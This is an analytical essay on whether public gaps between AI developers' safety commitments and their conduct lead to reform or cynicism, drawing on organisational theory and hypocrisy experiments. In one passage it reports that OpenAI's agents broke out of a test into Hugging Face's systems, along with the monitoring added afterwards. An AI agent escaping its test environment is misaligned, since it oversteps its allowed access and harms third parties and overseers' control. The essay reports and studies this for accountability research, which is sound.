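# Do gaps between AI developers' safety commitments and their conduct lead to reform or to cynicism?

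## What the gap is, and what reform and cynicism would look like

A safety commitment is a published promise by an AI developer to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. In August 2025 xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, wrote that it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. About a week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

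The score comes from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published with the model. In it, xAI said it was not worried because it did not expect people to use a coding tool widely as a general-purpose assistant. Once such a gap is public, the company can change its behaviour to match the promise, weaken the promise or carry on as before, and a government may intervene. Observers may get angry, wait for better evidence or stop believing anything the company publishes.

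### The commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any the industry had already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could sign without having any model covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI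 Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed this for the companies that signed in September 2023, comparing each company's models with its own best model instead of the industry's.

Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. These thresholds should be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. In the extreme, each company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

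Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, which names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the developer will apply at each. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could bring severe harm, including biological and chemical capability. According to Gallagher, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits Google to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or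 a material increase in performance".

### Four kinds of gap

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment still in force. Judging by the wording, xAI's release looks like a breach, because the limit had no exception for coding models and was still in the framework that xAI (2025) published at the end of December. But the August document describes its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", so the company could argue that they were optional.

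A developer reinterprets a commitment when it claims that the commitment did not apply to the conduct in question. OpenAI openly made such a claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 and classed as High in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher reports that two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, saw no ambiguity. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships, so the same event can often be described as either a breach or a reinterpretation, and anyone who uses only one of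 these descriptions takes a side.

A revision is any change to the text of a commitment, upward or downward. When a revision weakens the text, the gap is between what the company used to promise and what it promises now, and its conduct may still match the current wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists safeguards that the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do. The more demanding safeguards now appear in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It cites a collective action problem in which one developer pauses, the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3 of the policy also introduced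 Risk Reports, published assessments of the company's models that it aims to submit to outside review. The revision therefore weakened one promise and added another, so judging its overall direction requires going through it clause by clause.

Whether a weakening revision breaks a promise depends on what the older text allowed. The Seoul commitments let a company's approach evolve, but they also rule out deployment above the thresholds. Readers will accept Anthropic's third version as a permitted update only if they stress the freedom to evolve over the ban. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework already lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. A developer could use such a clause without breaching or revising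 its framework, though people who knew only the headline promise might well feel cheated.

Some commitments give outsiders nothing to check. The White House text has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but doesn't specify what would count as doing so. To score the companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and they entered a zero wherever they found no public document that proved fulfilment. A company with a zero may therefore still have kept its commitment. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight, the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have decent security reasons for not describing how it guards its model weights. Much more specific promises can also be hard to check. When the Midas Project asked Google about an upgraded reasoning mode in February 2026, a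 spokesperson answered that the company had run additional safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it from the spokesperson's answer.

### What can happen to the promise and the practice

Conduct reform brings what the organisation does closer to its commitment. For xAI, this would have meant retraining the coding model until it lied less than half the time, or withdrawing it.

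Retraction closes the gap by lowering or withdrawing the commitment rather than improving the conduct. xAI (2026) dropped the numerical MASK limit from the framework it put into effect in June 2026. The company now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. After a retraction, nobody can accuse the company of a new breach, and its compliance score may rise even though no model has become safer. A closed gap is therefore poor evidence of reform unless one knows whether the commitment or the conduct changed.

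An outside rule is a duty that comes from a law, a regulator, a court or a binding agreement, after the people with power to impose it have concluded that self-regulation failed. A new law alone doesn't meet this definition, because legislators may have intended to pass it whether or not developers broke their commitments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher attributes the laws' design to political necessity, since no bill could pass without building on what the industry already did. In 2023 the White House was already describing the voluntary commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

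The gap may also persist. Decoupling is a lasting separation between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, and recoupling is the later enforcement of a policy that the organisation had kept for show. A persistent gap need not mean bad faith, because organisations can also engage in aspirational talk, in which they state, perhaps sincerely, ideals they do not yet meet. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which its policy now requires, are openly aspirational. The company calls their contents public goals, "not hard commitments", and undertakes to grade its own progress against them. If Anthropic misses one of those goals, it has fallen short without breaking a promise, though people who hear about it second-hand may not recognise the difference.

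### Cynicism and its neighbours

Reform happens in the company, while cynicism develops in its audience, which includes customers, employees, legislators and the general public. Cynicism usually begins with perceived hypocrisy, an observer's belief that an organisation claims to be something it is not, but that belief can have quite different results.

Cynicism is a settled belief that an organisation lacks integrity, together with withdrawal from its appeals or contempt for them. The most important part of this definition is that the belief is settled, so no single piece of good news would change it. For example, an employee who has become cynical about her company's safety framework does not read the next version. If the company adopts a stricter safeguard, she takes it for publicity because she has already decided to discount good news from the company.

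Angry people and cynics can give the same answer in an opinion poll but behave in opposite ways. An angry person thinks that the company broke its word and that somebody can make it do better, so she writes to her representative or joins a campaign, which a cynic would not bother to do. Gallagher's article is an example of this anger. She accuses the leading developers of not following their own rules, then argues at length for independent verification and for minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves.

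Sceptics, by contrast, withhold belief until they see evidence, and revise their view when they do. They can still be scathing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the MASK test has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, but xAI could meet that objection by choosing a better test. The objection also shows a limit of this subject, since a company can keep a promise to the letter when the promise was not worth much. A survey that asks only whether people trust AI companies will group cynics, campaigners and sceptics together. To separate them, it would have to ask what evidence would change their minds and what they have done about their distrust.

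The same gap can therefore lead to both reform and cynicism, or to neither. A company may repair its conduct after its audience has stopped trusting it, or it may leave open a gap that hardly anyone notices. If it admits that it will no longer keep a promise, it can look honest to some people and treacherous to those who had relied on the promise. It also matters what people are cynical about. Someone who distrusts developers' promises but trusts legislatures may push harder for an outside rule, while someone who distrusts both takes no action. Whether cynicism helps reform or reduces the pressure for it is an empirical question that the definitions do not settle.

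### What would show that exposure caused a reform

Naming and shaming means publicising a violation of an accepted standard to press the violator to change. To show that it caused a developer to change, one has to establish at least that the developer decided to change, and did not merely announce the change, after the exposure. One also needs a comparison, such as a similar developer whose gap nobody exposed, or another commitment by the same developer that escaped attention. Finally, one has to rule out other pressures that might have caused the change, such as a new law, a rival's release, a customer's demand or a review that was already due.

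OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 shows how hard this is. In July its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to their computation. This sequence closely fits an account in which exposure leads to reform.

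But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One is the incident. The other is early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of cyber capability under the framework, which would presumably have called for stronger safeguards even if nothing had gone wrong in July. The incident was also a security failure, not just an embarrassment, and a company has reason to fix security failures even when nobody outside knows about them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists many changes made since the incident, including monitoring of every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. That is the company's own account, and only an outside inspection could confirm it.

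Comparing OpenAI with a rival would provide only limited evidence. If another developer with equally capable models adopted the same safeguards in the same months without a scandal, exposure would seem to explain little about why OpenAI adopted them. But the rival may have acted because it had watched OpenAI's trouble. Internal records of who decided what, and why, would be better evidence than either company's timeline, but outsiders rarely see them except through litigation, leaks or official inquiries.

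Explaining a retraction requires the same caution. xAI may have dropped its 50% limit out of embarrassment over the 71.9% score, but the framework without the limit also takes its risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Lawyers redrafting the document for a new regulatory scheme could also have removed the number for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Showing that exposure caused cynicism requires measuring comparable people before and after the exposure. Otherwise, existing distrust will look like an effect of the broken promise.

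## Theories of why a gap closes, lasts or grows

Scholars of organisations had been debating gaps between words and deeds for decades before any AI developer published a safety framework. They wrote about schools, hospitals, banks and oil companies, so applying their theories to AI takes some inference. They disagree mainly about how a published promise affects an organisation's conduct. Some think the promise hides the conduct or even substitutes for action, while others think it can slowly change what the organisation does.

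### Policies kept apart from practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt formal rules and departments for the legitimacy they bring. This would explain why such structures had spread so widely even though researchers kept finding that organisations ignored them. A society comes to regard certain professions and procedures as the proper way to handle a problem. Organisations that adopt them gain support and resources, whether or not they work, and those that don't look negligent. For example, once laws and public opinion treat safety and pollution as jobs for specialists, organisations hire the specialists.

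An organisation can run into trouble when it applies a policy to its work, because a general rule may suit a particular case badly and rules from different outside groups may contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan list four responses, each with a drawback. The organisation can refuse the policy and lose support, or follow it rigidly and become unable to manage its dealings with the outside world. It can admit that the policy does not fit the work, but then it loses the legitimacy that the policy earned. Or it can promise reform, but then it concedes that its present arrangements are not legitimate.

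Decoupling avoids all four. Managers keep the policy, state its goals vaguely, leave the daily work to professionals and inspect it as little as they can. Data on results become scarce. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Staff and outsiders help by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies. Meyer and Rowan do not consider this confidence fraudulent, because people committed to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly.

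On this theory, a gap should last longest where outsiders cannot judge the results. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but they would struggle to show that a school had produced a defective graduate. Some of an AI developer's work is easy for outsiders to judge and some is hard. Customers soon find out whether a coding model writes working code, but hardly anyone can tell whether a safeguard against a rare catastrophe works, since a year without a catastrophe proves little. If the theory is right, the same company will control its models' performance closely and its catastrophic-risk policy more loosely. Better tests might change this. Meyer and Rowan stress that an organisation's position can change, because people can redefine its product in ways that make the standards clearer or vaguer.

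The theory also predicts that organisations will resist inspection. An inspector's presence implies to everyone that good faith is not enough, and the inspector may find something embarrassing, so organisations prefer evaluations that are mostly ceremonial. The theory explains how a gap stays hidden better than it explains what a company does once somebody has exposed it.

A lasting gap does not prove that anyone planned it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found that decoupling can be intentional but can also emerge when parts of a company respond to pressure without coordination. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, likewise attribute it to a lack of will or capacity. The cause matters for reform, because shaming a company will not give it the staff it needs to run the tests it promised.

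### Talk in place of action

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), the Swedish organisation scholar Nils Brunsson argued that organisations facing inconsistent demands reflect those inconsistencies in their structures and outputs to win outside support. They set up subunits that conflict with one another, and their talk, decisions and products are inconsistent. An organisation keeps the support of two audiences by making a statement that one likes and taking the action that the other wants. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, but he treats it as a normal way of coping rather than a vice.

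He later added a stronger claim, quoted in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020): "Talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction". Suppose employees demand equal treatment for women and the employer sets up a council for gender equality. Everyone now believes somebody is dealing with the problem, so the pressure drops and the employer can postpone or halt action. The council has made action less likely than if the employer had done nothing.

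Brunsson's theory goes further than Meyer and Rowan's, in which a policy adopted for show leaves practice roughly unchanged. If Brunsson is right, a new safety framework could reassure legislators and reporters enough to reduce the developer's reason to install the safeguards. Criticism could also widen the gap, because developers will keep responding with statements if critics accept them. Talk can also compensate for conduct in the opposite direction. A developer that had quietly accepted expensive safeguards might talk to its investors mainly about speed, and observers who judged it by its talk would underrate its conduct.

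Christensen and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They cite BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign of 2001, which let the oil company endorse sustainability while it kept its focus on fossil fuel. But they object that Brunsson has replaced one simple causal story, in which words lead to deeds, with another in which words prevent them. They also think he looks at too short a period. He allows that talk may gradually turn into action, but claims that hypocrisy is mostly stable. An audience satisfied by an announcement in January may well want results by December, and only observation over time can show whether it does.

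### Talk that draws conduct after it

Much of this dispute is about whether words merely describe practice. In *Formative Perspectives on the Relation Between CSR Communication and CSR Practices*, Schoeneborn, Morsing and Crane (2020) use this question to divide research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning companies' social and environmental commitments. Some researchers treat a company's statements as accurate or inaccurate reports of its practice, while others think the statements help form that practice. On the second view, even an annual report on what a company has already done can affect what it does next. Schoeneborn and colleagues admit that few empirical studies have examined the idea.

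Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between words and action is not necessarily bad, because it can stimulate improvement. In their theory of aspirational talk, leaders describe the organisation as better than it is, which gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold it to. They notice how far it falls short and ask why. The organisation improves because its members have come to want the ideal, or because they are tired of being asked. A rule that companies may promise only what they already do would prevent this process.

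Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen later put more weight on how uncertain it is whether action follows talk. Their *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does by speaking and the effect on those who hear. A company that announces a safety goal makes a commitment by doing so, but whether anything follows depends on uptake, meaning how hearers understand the words and what they do with them. Christensen and colleagues say that words "misfire" when they fail to have their intended effect. They set aside the speaker's sincerity because it is hard to establish and does not decide whether the words succeed.

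They distinguish four modalities of aspirational talk. An organisation can move back and forth between them, and several may be present at once.

**Exploration** is talk, such as brainstorming, that the organisation shields from demands for immediate action. Engineers might discuss an ideal safeguard without anyone expecting them to build it that month. Exploration succeeds if it leads people to new ideas. It fails if participants grow impatient with discussion that never leads anywhere, or refuse to join in.

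**Formulation** is the drafting of an overall aim, usually by senior managers, in a document such as a vision statement. Vagueness helps here because people who want different things can support the same sentence, and managers keep their options open. But it can also make some readers cynical or apathetic and lead others to read in more than the managers intended. BP's slogan, for example, inspired numerous parodies and increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuel.

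In **implementation**, the organisation has published its aim and people expect results, so vagueness is now a hindrance. Talk succeeds if it moves employees, activists, journalists or regulators to press for action, and it commits the organisation more strongly when a recognised senior figure has spoken in public. It needs an audience that believes companies should keep their word and suspects that this one is not doing so. It fails if nobody is paying attention, or after what Christensen and colleagues call "aspirational inflation", in which companies announce so many lofty aims that people stop expecting any to matter.

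**Evaluation** is talk that explains why the organisation fell short. The organisation may deny the criticism, blame outside conditions, describe the lapse as a necessary diversion, or accept responsibility and promise to do better. The explanation works if the audience accepts it as sufficient. But audiences get used to excuses, so the same explanation may become less effective with repetition. A new promise to improve starts the cycle again.

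A sentence such as "We will not deploy a dangerous model" may therefore unite a company's leaders while they draft a policy, but be useless a year later to an employee who wants to know whether a particular model may ship.

Aspirational talk also depends on sceptics and angry critics to press for results, but it tends to wear them out. On this theory, a series of unkept promises may bring improvement for a while, then gradually stop doing so as critics turn into cynics who no longer listen.

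The theory can explain any outcome, a weakness its defenders have not fixed. They can say the talk worked if conduct improves, and otherwise that it misfired or needs more time. Nobody can refute the theory without first specifying how long to wait and what would count as improvement. Aspirations still unmet after ten years look much like what Brunsson calls hypocrisy.

### Caught by one's own words

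The political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how assemblies write constitutions, called a related effect the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who wants something for selfish reasons cannot say so in public and has to appeal to a principle. Listeners would see through a principle that matched his interest perfectly, so he chooses one that serves it slightly less well. When that principle later works against him, he cannot easily drop it without revealing that he never believed it. He ends up behaving somewhat better than he would if he could argue openly from self-interest, although his motives have not improved.

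The entrapment argument extends this reasoning from speakers in a debate to organisations with published policies. Christensen and colleagues take it from Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert's study of banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the environmental and social risks of projects they finance. An organisation adopts a standard, perhaps for show, and critics and employees quote it back at the organisation. The organisation defends itself by saying it takes the standard seriously, which gives the critics more to quote, and in time it takes corrective measures. Haack and his co-authors called the trap "moral entrapment" and its result "creeping commitment". Human rights scholars make a similar argument about the Soviet bloc's signing of the Helsinki accords in 1975.

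Entrapment can work even when a promise was insincere, but only if somebody keeps quoting the promise and the organisation has no comfortable way to withdraw it. AI developers have an easier way out than a delegate in Elster's assembly, who cannot simply announce that he has revised his principles as the debate evolved. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and the more acceptable the explanation sounds, the less the original promise binds them.

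### Following a policy that does not serve its end

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say. They also argue that a second kind of decoupling has meanwhile become more common and more consequential, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. They call this a gap between means and ends.

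*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Nestlé, which made substantive efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain. Many years later, these efforts had not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. An auditor who checked only whether the company ran its programme would have found nothing wrong.

According to Bromley and Powell, as organisations try to monitor and evaluate work whose effects they cannot clearly see, their internal structures grow more and more complex, they reform constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals.

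A developer could get into the same position with its safety framework if it ran every test on its list, published the scores and added the promised safeguards, but the tests failed to measure the relevant danger. The LessWrong post made this kind of objection to xAI's use of the MASK test. If Bromley and Powell's three consequences apply here too, the developer would hire more people to run and document evaluations, keep revising the framework, and take researchers away from studying the danger itself. None of these signs would be conclusive, because a company that was learning quickly would also hire evaluators and revise its framework.

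An undemanding framework poses a slightly different problem from an ineffective one. A developer can comply without changing anything if it sets its danger threshold so high that no model it plans to build will reach it, or if it promises only the safeguards it already has. Developers can score well on compliance under either kind of framework, so critics have no breach to point to. To name and shame a developer, they would have to attack the standard itself, which takes more expertise than pointing out a broken promise and is less newsworthy.

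Closing the first kind of gap can even open the second. Athanasopoulou and colleagues explain that monitoring and transparency can reduce the gap between policy and practice, but making practices achieve their purpose is much harder. They cite earlier research suggesting that strict pressure to comply makes the second gap worse, because it leaves companies less room to fit their methods to local conditions. The companies in their own study that did better kept learning about local conditions and adapting to them. Such adaptation is hard for outsiders to evaluate, since a developer that departs from its framework because it has found a better test may look like one that is making excuses.

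A developer whose breach has just become public may find it safest to follow the letter of its framework carefully. That would count as conduct reform, but whether it made anyone safer would depend on the framework.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures might combine. Suppose a developer has promised a safeguard but not installed it. If it honoured the promise, it would lose 100 in money and time. If it withdrew the promise, it would lose 40, mostly through bad publicity. If it left the gap open, it would lose nothing unless somebody exposed the breach, in which case it would lose 150.

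If the chance of exposure is 20%, the developer's average loss from keeping the gap is 0.2 × 150 = 30. It would lose more by withdrawing or honouring the promise, so the gap persists. If the chance is 80%, the average loss from keeping the gap rises to 0.8 × 150 = 120. Honouring the promise would now be better than keeping the gap, but the developer withdraws the promise because it would then lose only 40. It switches from hiding the gap to withdrawing the promise once the chance of exposure passes 40/150, or about 27%.

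With these numbers, exposure can't produce reform, even if it is certain or costs ten times as much, because withdrawing the promise still costs less than honouring it. Reform requires withdrawal to cost more than 100 and the chance of exposure to be high enough. If withdrawal costs 110, the developer honours its promise only when the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, so it does so at 80% but keeps the gap at 20%. In general, honouring the promise has to cost less than withdrawing it and less than the average cost of keeping the gap.

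Making promises harder to withdraw can therefore lead developers to hide breaches if monitoring remains weak. At a 50% chance of exposure, a developer expects to lose 75 by keeping the gap. If it would lose 40 by withdrawing the promise, it will withdraw openly, but if it would lose 110, it will leave the promise in place and hide the breach. Making withdrawal harder may also discourage a careful developer from promising anything.

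Once the breach is public, the developer has already incurred the cost of 150 and must again choose between honouring the commitment at a cost of 100 and withdrawing it at a cost of 40. If those two costs have not changed, it withdraws. Exposure leads to reform at this point only if it changes them, for instance because customers now insist on the safeguard or legislators threaten to penalise anyone who drops it.

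The example treats the developer as a single calculating actor, but some of its staff may sincerely want the safeguard and see it as a benefit. If they have enough influence, the developer may keep its promise even without a threat of exposure. The example also assumes that the developer knows about the gap, which may be false if the decoupling emerged without a plan.

This account also leaves out competitors. A developer loses more by honouring a promise if rivals skip the safeguard and take its customers, and loses less by withdrawing the promise if rivals have already withdrawn theirs. Concern about rivals also figures in Anthropic's 2026 revision. A rule that bound all developers would change both losses at once. The developer can also reinterpret the promise, which may be less damaging than withdrawing it if the wording is vague. These losses would change over time. Entrapment would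 make withdrawal more damaging as critics kept quoting the promise, while widespread cynicism would make it less damaging to be caught breaking the promise, because an audience that already expects breaches has little trust left to lose.

### What each theory expects

The organisation scholars write more about whether practice catches up with policy than about companies that withdraw the policy, so the entries under retraction in the table below mostly extend their reasoning to that case.

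| Theory | Conduct reform if | Retraction if | Persistence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies for legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Outsiders can judge results and inspect the work | Outsiders no longer expect such a policy | Results are hard to judge and having the policy earns support |
| Talk in place of action (Brunsson) | Audiences stop accepting words as a substitute | The audience that the promise pleased loses its importance | Audiences want incompatible things and statements satisfy some of them; the gap may grow |
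| Aspirational talk (Christensen and colleagues) | Hearers take the words seriously and press for results | Hearers accept the explanation for giving up the aim | Hearers are inattentive, bored or cynical |
| Civilising hypocrisy and entrapment (Elster; Haack and co-authors) | Critics keep quoting the promise and dropping it would be humiliating | The organisation has a respectable way to drop it | Nobody holds the organisation to its words |
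| Means and ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | Monitoring enforces the policy, though its purpose may remain unmet | The organisation finds that the policy does not work and drops it | Nobody can see clearly whether the policy serves its purpose |
| Illustrative calculation | Honouring costs less than withdrawal and less than the average cost of keeping the gap | Withdrawal is the cheapest course | Exposure is unlikely or does little harm |

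## Experiments on how people react to hypocrisy

Entrapment requires an audience that objects when an organisation contradicts itself, while Brunsson's kind of hypocrisy requires one that a statement can satisfy. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such audiences by describing to participants a person or company that says one thing and does another, then asking for their opinions. Other experimenters have put participants in the hypocrite's position and tested whether their behaviour improved. None of these experiments involved an AI developer, so applying their results to one requires inference.

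### Why people dislike hypocrites

Somebody who condemns cheating and then cheats does no more harm than somebody who cheats quietly, yet people usually judge the hypocrite more harshly. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) attribute this to false signalling. When a speaker condemns a wrong, listeners conclude that he doesn't commit it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation he hasn't earned. On this theory, people mind the deception much more than the inconsistency.

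Jordan and colleagues tested the theory in five studies. In the first, 619 people read stories about possible misconduct: an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, an employee missing a team deadline and a member of a hiking club having an affair. In each story, either the character whom participants would later rate or someone else condemned the misconduct. Some versions also revealed how the rated character behaved. Condemning the misconduct improved his ratings only when participants knew nothing about his own conduct. In the second study, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he did not do such things.

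In the third study, participants thought worse of an illegal music downloader who had condemned the practice than of one who had lied by flatly denying that he did it.

In the fourth study, Jordan and colleagues tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes engage in it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. Jordan called the extent of this forgiveness "striking" in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. But in the final study, participants did not forgive a hypocrite who admitted to an unrelated, equally serious wrong instead of the one he condemned.

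If people judge companies in the same way, a developer could publish a demanding safety standard without much risk, as long as it also listed where it falls short. Anthropic's roadmaps come close to this because they set public goals and the company grades its own progress. But the honest hypocrites volunteered their admission. A developer that admits a shortfall only after a watchdog has found it has already benefited from a reputation it didn't deserve, and the theory gives no reason to expect people to forgive it.

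### When a company contradicts itself

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, varied whether consumers learned of a firm's statement on social responsibility before or after they learned of conduct that contradicted it. Consumers perceived more hypocrisy when the statement came first, as it does when a company makes a promise and later breaks it. The contradiction raised perceived hypocrisy in both orders, enough that a statement could do the firm more harm than good. Consumers who perceived hypocrisy thought the firm less responsible, and therefore liked it less.

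In a second study, Wagner and colleagues varied how abstract the firm's policy statement was. The choice of wording could reduce the risk of making the statement before the conduct and could make a later statement more effective. In a third, they tried inoculation, which prepares an audience in advance for criticism it may hear. This reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the statement or the conduct came first. A firm can therefore appear less hypocritical by changing its wording and timing, without changing what it does.

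*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (2024), published in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, reports six experiments on how people react when the news contradicts a company's account of itself. In Study 1, 338 participants from an American university compared two situations involving an invented firm, Nova. In one, Nova reported progress on its carbon footprint, human rights and community investment while a news organisation reported decline. In the other, both reported bad results. On a scale from 1 (the conflicting news is better) to 7 (the consistent bad news is better), the average answer was 5.01, about a point above neutral. Many of those who preferred the consistent bad news said that the firm was at least honest or not lying. About half of those who preferred the conflicting news said that some sign of improvement was better than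 none.

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 300 Americans online and showed them part of a real sustainability report by Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery. One group also read an edited news article saying that Caterpillar had spent over $16 million on lobbying, mainly to block action on climate change. They rated Caterpillar's hypocrisy at 5.27 on a 7-point scale, against 3.03 among people who hadn't read the article. Their odds of writing a message in response to a Caterpillar tweet were about 22 times as high. Odds are the number of people who wrote divided by the number who didn't, so the share who wrote was less than 22 times as high. If 5% of the comparison group had written a message, for example, this ratio would imply that about 54% of the article's readers did.

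The gap of more than two points probably exaggerates the effect of the contradiction. People in the comparison group had read nothing bad about Caterpillar, so some of the difference may be plain disapproval of its lobbying. Study 3 better separates disapproval from the effect of the contradiction. The researchers varied whether Nova's own report was good or bad, and whether a tweet from *Forbes* magazine praised Nova, criticised it or was absent. Among the 185 people whose answers they could use, those who saw conflicting information rated Nova's hypocrisy at 4.34, only about half a point above the 3.81 for everyone else. The 4.34 average may understate the reaction to an ordinary broken promise, because the conflicting cases included some in which *Forbes* praised a company that had reported poor results, which few people would call hypocrisy.

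Studies 4 and 5 extended the outcomes to buying, investing and job-seeking. In Study 4, 107 people, most of them British, saw graphs of Nova's improving record, and about half also saw graphs in which *Forbes* showed the record getting worse. In Study 5, 156 British adults read about a fictional equipment maker, and about half learned that it had spent money to block climate action. Learning this raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.31 points. The researchers estimate that this rise lowered interest in buying the firm's products by 0.92 points on a 7-point scale and interest in working there by 0.85, while moral outrage rose by 1.2. However, participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so someone annoyed with the firm might have marked it down on every question. Perceived hypocrisy would then be a result of the annoyance rather than its cause.

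### Bad motives, bad results and good reputations

In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs separate perceptions of hypocrisy that arise from deceptive practices from those that arise from mere inconsistency. For example, a company may work against a target while praising it, or it may try to meet the target and miss. In Study 6 of *Hypocrites!*, people were no more forgiving of inconsistency than of deception, contrary to what one would expect.

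The researchers showed 450 people, nearly all British, graphs of improving social performance at either Clorox, chosen for its excellent reputation, or Monsanto, chosen for its very poor one. A third then read that the company had spent over $3 million lobbying against carbon rules, a third read that it had made no progress towards its goals, and the rest read nothing further. Perceived hypocrisy did not differ significantly between those who read about the lobbying and those who read about the lack of progress.

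Reputation had a larger effect. The table shows how many points higher perceived hypocrisy was, on the 7-point scale, than among people who read no bad news.

| News about the company | Clorox (high credibility) | Monsanto (low credibility) |
|---|---|---|
| It lobbied against its stated goals | 1.27 | 0.52 |
| It made no progress towards them | 1.30 | 0.62 |

The researchers had instead predicted that a good reputation would protect a company. Monsanto still received worse ratings overall, but the bad news changed opinions of it less. If this holds for AI developers, a developer that has built its reputation on safety would lose more from breaking a commitment than one of which people expected little. The result also gives some support to the idea that being caught harms a company less once its audience has become cynical.

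This comparison uses only two companies, which differ in many ways besides reputation. Ioannou and colleagues (2023) found that a strong reputation for capability reduced the damage that greenwashing did to customer satisfaction. They used data on many real firms, so their result is more realistic, but cause and effect are less certain. A reputation for good products may also protect a company in a way that a reputation for good character does not.

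Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judged competent hypocrites more severely because they saw the contradiction as more deliberate and self-interested. This happened even when the hypocrites were competent in an unrelated field. AI developers employ some of the most skilled engineers in the world, so the public may well assume that a missed safety test was deliberate. Outsiders may not believe a company that blames poor coordination, even when that is the true cause.

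### The reward for promising too much

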